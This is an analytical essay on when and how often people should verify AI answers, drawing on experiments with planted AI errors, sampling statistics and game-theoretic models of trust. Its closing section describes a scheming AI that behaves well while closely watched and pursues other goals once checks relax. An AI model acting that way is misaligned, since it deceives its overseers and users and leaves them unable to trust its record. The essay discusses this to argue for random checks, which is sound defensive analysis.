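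Of the 52 people in the analysis, 24 read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75% and disappear at 60%. The other 28 read that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, which would shrink below 90% and disappear at 75%. In the end, Johnson paid everyone the full £4.50.

With the AI's help, the group with higher stakes took longer over each picture but was no more accurate. It also made significantly more errors on the pictures the AI got wrong. When participants had been right on their own but the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 33% of the time with higher stakes and 42% with lower stakes. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

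Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a bad policy. Participants had a fair chance to learn the AI's error rate, because they first practised on 20 pictures that showed both its suggestion and the true diagnosis, and it was wrong on six. Accepting every suggestion in the main task would have given an accuracy of 70%, enough for about two thirds of the £1.50 bonus but none of the £4.50 bonus. Participants offered the larger bonus had to do better than the AI to earn any of it, but they deferred to its errors more often than those offered the smaller one.

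But participants did respond to higher stakes by spending more time on the check they had, which was to look for the symptoms again. With lower stakes, the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time. Johnson concludes that with higher stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took. The estimates instead suggest that extra time made no difference, because multiplying the odds ratio for time (3.09) by the adjustment for higher stakes (0.32) gives about 1. The problem seems to have been that checking caught too few errors, rather than that participants refused to check.

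The sample is small, and both groups gave the task a median importance rating of five out of five. The experiment may therefore have changed how much money people hoped to earn without changing how much they cared about being right.

### Errors planted in the laboratory

The participants' best defence is that the AI was wrong far more often in these experiments than people have reason to expect. It was wrong half the time in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, Fregosi and colleagues, and Shaw and Nave, and 30% of the time in Johnson's. Steyvers and colleagues planted no errors, but they chose questions to cover the full range of the models' confidence, and the models got 37% to 50% of them wrong. By comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 got about 8% of trivia questions wrong in a test by Meyer and colleagues. Rathi and colleagues found that even GPT-4o, a much older model, was wrong in only 11%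 to 18% of its confidently worded answers, depending on the language.

Someone who has used good chatbots for a year has no reason to suspect that a researcher has set up the chatbot in a laboratory study to give false answers. Her trust is reasonable given her past experience, and it misleads her only because the researcher has raised the error rate without telling her.

Shaw and Nave's results can be used to estimate how accurate participants would be if they behaved the same way with a better chatbot. In the first experiment, participants got 71.0% right when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. With a chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time, they would have got about 69% right, compared with 45.8% without it. They would have done better without it only if it was wrong more than about 64% of the time.

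Researchers plant errors because natural ones can be too rare to study easily. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, about 70% of people who ask it seven questions will never see a mistake, so an experiment would need very many participants to measure how people respond to one. Planting errors lets researchers measure how many a reader catches, but not whether her general policy for checking answers is sensible, because that also depends on how common errors normally are. If people accept 80% of wrong answers and 5% of answers are wrong, they will accept about four wrong answers in every 100. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm those errors do. The figure might be higher in practice, because people may look less carefully when errors are rare.

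The experiments also rarely record whether participants checked the answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people respond to AI answers. It classifies all 18 as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. In most of this research, someone who doubted an answer, checked it badly and then accepted it is recorded the same way as someone who accepted it without thinking.

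Courts sometimes accept a similar defence. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misinformed a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The customer could have checked but had good reason to expect an airline's chatbot to know the airline's own rules. By contrast, courts have faulted lawyers who submitted invented citations for failing to make the checks their profession requires.

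One objection to this defence is that people stay confident even after the AI has given them wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it. Those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. But participants had no feedback, so they could lose confidence only by noticing the errors themselves. People working alone were also overconfident. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 20 points, compared with 26 points for those with the chatbot. If the chatbot had been wrong 5% of the time, the same 77% confidence would have been only about eight points too high.

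The reply is stronger for the group that got feedback. If a chatbot is normally wrong 5% of the time, the chance of two or more wrong answers out of four is only about 1.4%, so a participant who saw that happen had good evidence that this chatbot was unusually bad. Payment and feedback together raised the share of wrong answers that participants rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, so many of them learned quickly. Accepting the other 57.7% is harder to justify, although participants accepted some of those answers before they had seen any errors.

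The evidence that people respond weakly to stakes is less persuasive. Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the money. Johnson varied the stakes without adding feedback, and people worked harder when the stakes were higher but were no better at finding the AI's mistakes. People who respond to higher stakes with more effort are following the break-even rule, even if their only check is a poor one.

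A more serious objection is that past experience with good chatbots explains why people trust AI answers in general, but not why they trust some more than others. Someone who believes that chatbots are right 95% of the time has no obvious reason to believe a 115-word explanation more than a 34-word one. Yet participants studied by Steyvers and colleagues trusted the longer explanations more, even though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants in the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues rated high-confidence suggestions as more useful than low-confidence ones (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), although the labels were nearly worthless. It was at least reasonable to guess that a high-confidence label meant a suggestion was more likely to be right, but trusting length is harder to justify because a model can easily write a long explanation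 for a wrong answer.

Readers can also trust AI on one task because it did well on another. In the interview with The Capitol Forum, Shaw describes people who get good results from AI on coding and then rely on it in areas where its accuracy is very different. They have real evidence but apply it too widely, as Wu did when he went from questions about timing to a question about herbicides.

Some problems remain even when errors occur naturally rather than being planted. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Bean and others in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong with a patient and what to do about it. These participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using whatever resources they normally would. But they may have relied on the model too little or asked it the wrong questions, so the study doesn't support checking everything.

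A general reminder that AI makes mistakes seems to do little. In another study that Blanchard and colleagues review, medical students were about as likely to take ChatGPT's diagnostic advice whether or not they saw the standard warning that it can make mistakes. Telling people where a particular AI tends to fail worked better, and helped them verify errors in three kinds of task. Readers can use that information, unlike a general warning, to decide which answers are most likely to be worth checking.

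## Repeated use: how much checking it takes to justify checking less

Someone who uses the same AI every day needs a general policy for checking its answers, as well as a decision about each one. A few months of good answers can justify checking less, but only if she checked enough of them to know they were good.

### The dispute over automation complacency

Psychologists who study pilots and other operators debated this long before chatbots existed. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks by hand. They caught 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The researchers attributed the lower rate to complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with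 the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

Moray and Inagaki replied that missed failures don't prove complacency. A person with several things to watch will miss some failures even if she divides her attention optimally, so she is complacent only if she monitors the automation less often than is optimal. For example, the best policy for the analyst from earlier sections was to test no formulas when making rough estimates, which catches 0% of errors. Judged by errors caught, she would look more complacent than the operators who caught 33%.

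Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to calculate the optimal monitoring rate for a flight simulation with one automated task. Their model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier data, participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it in a way that incurred a higher penalty. But these participants became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson regard as inconsistent with complacency.

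This only partly defends the operators, who still monitored less efficiently than they could have, but it suggests that they were learning a difficult task rather than growing careless. The finding that reliability makes no difference to the best monitoring pattern should not be applied to AI answers, because under the break-even rule each check is worth less when errors are rarer. Moray and Inagaki's argument still applies, though, because nobody can call a user complacent without first working out how much checking would have been best.

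### What a check teaches the user

Under the break-even rule, a check is worth what it is expected to save on one answer. When someone uses an AI repeatedly, a check also gives them evidence about later answers, so it can be worth doing even when the current answer alone wouldn't justify it.

Suppose the analyst starts using a new model to write formulas for monthly reports. She thinks there is a 90% chance that 1.5% of its formulas are wrong and a 10% chance that 17.1% are. Her overall estimate of the error rate is 3.1%, below her break-even rate of 4.2%. If she needs only one formula, she should skip the test, because testing it would lose her about half a minute on average.

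If she expects to use 500 formulas, she can test the first 30 and keep testing only if she finds at least two errors. Compared with never testing, this policy wastes an average of 69 minutes if the model is the better one and saves about 48 hours if it is the worse one. Weighted by her estimates of how likely each case is, the average saving is 228 minutes. The 30 tests would not be worthwhile if she expected to use fewer than about 60 formulas in all.

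### How many clean checks are enough

Most users can't narrow the possibilities to two error rates. They can instead spot-check a random sample of answers to estimate how often the rest are wrong.

If the true error rate is *e*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with finding no errors in the sample. The bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

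| Use of the answer | Break-even error rate | Clean checks needed | Time to make them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimate | 25% | 12 | 24 min |
| Monthly report | 4.2% | 72 | 2.4 hours |
| Budget | 1% | 300 | 10 hours |
| Legal citation | 0.09% | about 3,400 | about 285 hours |

These numbers hold only if a check catches every error. If it catches only a share *d* of them, the user needs 1/*d* times as many clean checks. The analyst's test catches 80%, so she needs 90 clean checks for the monthly report and 375 for the budget. In Song's experiment, a model reviewing its own work caught about 27% of errors. If she relied on that kind of review, she would need about 267 clean reviews for the monthly report.

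A good model can easily fail to produce a clean sample. Even with perfect checks, a model that is wrong 1% of the time has only a 48% chance of getting through 72 without an error. If the analyst finds one error, she needs about 114 checks in total to support the same 4.2% bound, and if she finds two, about 151. (Extending the sample until the result looks good makes the bound slightly too optimistic.)

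The upper bound is also stricter than the break-even rule, which compares average losses and so requires only the expected error rate. If the analyst starts by treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, *n* clean checks lower her expected rate to 1/(*n* + 2). She needs 22 clean checks to reach 4.2% and 98 to reach 1%, and even that starting point is pessimistic for a current model. The expected rate is enough if she is only deciding how to use her own time, but the upper bound makes more sense if she has to justify the policy to a client or an employer.

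For rare and serious decisions, personal experience can almost never justify skipping a check. In the invented example of Wu, the sesame farmer, herbicide advice had a break-even error rate of about 0.14%. To show that the AI's error rate was that low, Wu would need about 2,160 checks of herbicide advice with no errors found, which would take nearly six years at one a day. Calling the advice line each time he sprayed would be much easier. A lawyer has the same difficulty with citations, although 100 lawyers in a firm could share the work at about 34 look-ups each if they used the same tool for similar research.

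### Which answers to sample

A sample supports conclusions only about answers like the ones in it. Suppose 60 of the analyst's 72 clean checks were on formulas that add up figures and 12 were on formulas that handle dates. The bound for all 72 is about 4.2%, but the bound for date formulas is 25%. Since the overall error rate can be low even when the rate for one kind of formula is high, she needs a separate sample for each kind before she stops testing it.

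The sample must also include confident answers. A reader who checks only when the model sounds unsure learns little about how often the confident answers she accepts are wrong. In Sánchez's document test, someone who checked only the GPT-5.6 Sol answers marked below 90% confidence would have checked none in the clean condition and never discovered the 17.1% error rate.

Picking answers at random avoids a similar problem. If the analyst tests the formulas that look odd to her, she will probably overestimate the error rate of the rest. If she tests the quickest ones to test, she may underestimate it, because short formulas give the model fewer chances to go wrong.

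*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a course at Lehigh University that teaches students to vary their checking by task. Students verify every citation that a general-purpose chatbot generates. When a research tool extracts information from papers it can open, they check a 25% sample, stratified to cover each kind of item. Gogovi argues that students who put the same effort into checking everything waste time and don't develop the judgement that expert use requires.

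Varying the checks by task makes sense, but a fixed percentage is a poor way to set sample size. If a student checks 10 of 40 extracted items and finds no errors, more than a fifth of the 40 could still be wrong. If she checks the same share of 1,200 items, or 300, a clean result supports an error rate below 1%. Gogovi bases the rule of checking every citation on hallucination rates of 30% to 50% from older studies, and current models may do much better. A student who follows the rule can see whether they do by recording her results.

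### What unchecked answers teach

A user also learns something from answers she never checks, because some errors come to light on their own, but many don't. Suppose 17.1% of the formulas in the monthly reports are wrong, but the analyst hears about only one error in five. She sees errors in 3.4% of the formulas, which is below her break-even rate of 4.2%, so her experience seems to justify skipping the test and saving six minutes each time.

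Ahana Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, built this problem into a simulation of 400 users. In each of 100 rounds, a user solves a task alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or verifies it. Only verification shows whether the AI's answer is correct. Accepting an answer gives a weaker signal that makes the answer look better than it was. Users of a poor AI therefore ended up trusting it slightly more if they didn't verify its answers (0.534 on a scale from 0 to 1) than if they did (0.497).

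The effect was much larger when seeing peers accept answers unchecked made it more attractive for users to do the same. With a poor AI and hard tasks, users verified 29% of the time without this influence and 0.2% of the time when it was strongest. The simulation's measure of overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52, although the AI was no worse. Because users rarely verified answers, they produced almost none of the evidence that could have corrected their trust.

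That measure is based on outcomes, so even a user who follows the best policy can score above zero. Ahana Biswas therefore also reports regret, which is how much worse users do than they would have done by always making the best choice.

Making checks easier was the weakest remedy in the simulation. It raised verification from 4% to 12% but didn't reduce regret. Showing users how many of their peers verified answers raised verification to 100% and cut regret from 0.22 to 0.07. However, this comparison is weak evidence of which remedy would work best in an office. In the simulation, seeing every peer verify increased the appeal of verifying by as much as the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one, while seeing every peer skip it had less than a third of that effect.

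The simulation involved no human participants, and it assumed that unchecked answers tend to look better than they are. It shows how mistaken trust could persist, but not how common such trust is.

### Trust carried from one task to another

Users of a general-purpose chatbot must also decide how much its performance on one task reveals about another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju studied this with 240 American adults in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). Participants did ten rounds each of finding grammatical errors, planning trips and answering questions about pictures, in random order. In each round, they either accepted a simulated AI's answer or gave their own, then saw the right answer. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures.

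Participants who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. So someone who had correctly judged the AI to be 90% accurate on pictures would start the next task rating its accuracy about 18 to 24 points higher than someone who had correctly judged it to be 30% accurate on grammar would.

Shreyan Biswas and colleagues compare this with a rational user who starts afresh on each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict. A model that does well on one task is often good in general, so its record elsewhere deserves some weight when the user has no better evidence. Giving it a third of the weight might even be reasonable. Wu's mistake was relying on his experience with timing questions for an expensive decision about herbicides, when he could have checked the new kind of advice with a phone call.

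Participants' learning within each task is harder to defend. They changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, required. For example, a user who has no idea how accurate an AI is, and so expects it to be right 50% of the time, should lower that estimate to 33% after one wrong answer. If she adjusted half as much, she would lower it only to about 42%. People who learn this slowly check a good model for too long and a bad one too little.

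This happened even though participants saw the right answer after every round, so people who rarely check may learn even more slowly. The answers were scripted and participants could not check them before deciding, so the experiment measured how people learn about an AI but not how they would adjust their checking. The result is still a good reason to keep a written tally of checks and errors instead of relying on an impression of the AI's performance.

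### When to start checking again

A clean record justifies checking less only while the model and the questions stay much the same. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and a new version isn't always better at a particular task. The old version's record is some evidence about the new one, so the analyst doesn't have to start over, but she should check for a large decline. If the new version got 17.1% of formulas wrong, 20 tests would reveal at least one error about 95% of the time and take her 40 minutes.

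The analyst needs a new sample for a new kind of question, as with the date formulas, and a larger one when the stakes are higher. If 72 clean checks justified skipping tests for the monthly report, they are still good evidence when she moves on to the budget, but she needs 300 in total there. Higher stakes are an especially useful signal to check more because she can usually anticipate them, whereas she may not be able to see a decline in the model.

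Finding an error should restart checking in some cases but not others. If the analyst finds her first error after 300 clean checks, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. She should resume testing budget formulas, but she can keep skipping tests for the monthly report, where the break-even error rate is 4.2%. Two errors in the next 20 checks would be more worrying, because a model that is wrong 1% of the time would do that badly less than 2% of the time. If the formula failed because of blank cells, she should also check other formulas whose inputs might include blank cells, including those she has already accepted.

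Someone who stops checking altogether won't find these errors until they cause trouble. If the analyst tests one formula in ten, she spends an average of 12 seconds per formula. If the model's error rate rose to 17.1%, she would discover an error after about 73 formulas on average, of which 12 or 13 would be wrong. Testing one in four takes an average of 30 seconds per formula, and she would discover an error after about 29 formulas, five of them wrong. More frequent testing is more worthwhile when she has reason to expect a change or when each error would do more harm.

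### When the checked party can take advantage

In all these calculations, the chance of error doesn't depend on whether anyone is checking. That may be false for a shopping assistant whose owner earns more from some products than from others. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) uses game theory to study partners who can exploit trust, defined as checking a partner's actions less often.

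In their model, two players meet repeatedly, and each chooses in every round whether to cooperate. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Finding out whether the other player cooperated costs 0.25, and a typical game lasts 50 rounds. The players can follow several strategies:

- A tit-for-tat player cooperates at first and then copies her partner's last move, so she pays for a check in every round.
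- A truster plays tit-for-tat until her partner has cooperated for three rounds. She then keeps cooperating and checks only 25% of the time. If she discovers that her partner has defected (failed to cooperate), she returns to tit-for-tat.
- An exploiter cooperates until the truster trusts him, then defects in every round.
- Other players always cooperate or always defect.

With an honest partner, checking lowers tit-for-tat's payoff by 12.5 over 50 rounds, and the truster's by about 3.7. But an exploiter gains at the truster's expense until the next check. How much he gains depends on how often the truster checks, and can be calculated from the model's payoff formulas.

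| Chance of a check in each round once trust is established | Average rounds of exploitation | Exploiter's total payoff | Payoff to each of two honest trusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 10.3 | 46.3 |
| 4% | 21 | 44.9 | 48.8 |
| 2% | 31 | 63.6 | 49.0 |

At a 25% checking rate, exploitation is a poor strategy because it sacrifices a long, beneficial relationship for four good rounds, but at 2% it earns more points than honesty. Reducing the rate from 25% to 2% gains each member of an honest pair less than 3 points, so they give up little by keeping the extra checks as protection against exploitation.

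Han and colleagues simulated populations in which players tended to copy whoever was doing better. Trusters were the most common type when each check lowered a player's score by up to about 0.3. They did best when they checked at an intermediate rate, because checking too often lost them the savings from trust and checking too rarely could let exploiters take over. Exploiters also dominated when interactions were short and the stakes were very high, because there were too few later rounds to make up for being cheated. In longer games, trusters did well even at high stakes.

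The model is deliberately unfavorable to trusters, since exploiters know exactly when the trust begins. It also assumes that a check always reveals the truth. But its checks also serve to discourage the other party from cheating, a purpose they don't have with an ordinary chatbot mistake.

A follow-up, *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2026), let players make honest mistakes and added games in which cheating is less tempting. Trusters sometimes did better because they didn't notice every mistake. A tit-for-tat player notices each one and retaliates, which can end cooperation between two honest partners. Reducing the chance of a check from 25% to 4% increased cooperation in the games with less temptation but reduced it in the original game. This suggests a user can check less often when the other party has little to gain from misleading her.

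People do seem to cut back on checks in this way. Perret and colleagues cite an investment game experiment in which people monitored their partners less when monitoring cost more, and less in later rounds.

They also compare the exploiter to a scheming AI, which appears to share its developers' goals while they watch it closely and pursues other goals once they relax. The rule of three fails against such a system, because 300 clean checks support an error rate of at most 1% only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is checking, and an exploiter's record is perfect until he has won the truster's confidence. Checks at random times help if the system can't tell when one is coming, but they protect a user less well against a partner who behaves honestly until cheating once would gain more than continuing the relationship. Someone who has bought groceries through a shopping assistant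 for years without a problem should still compare prices herself before it buys her a car.
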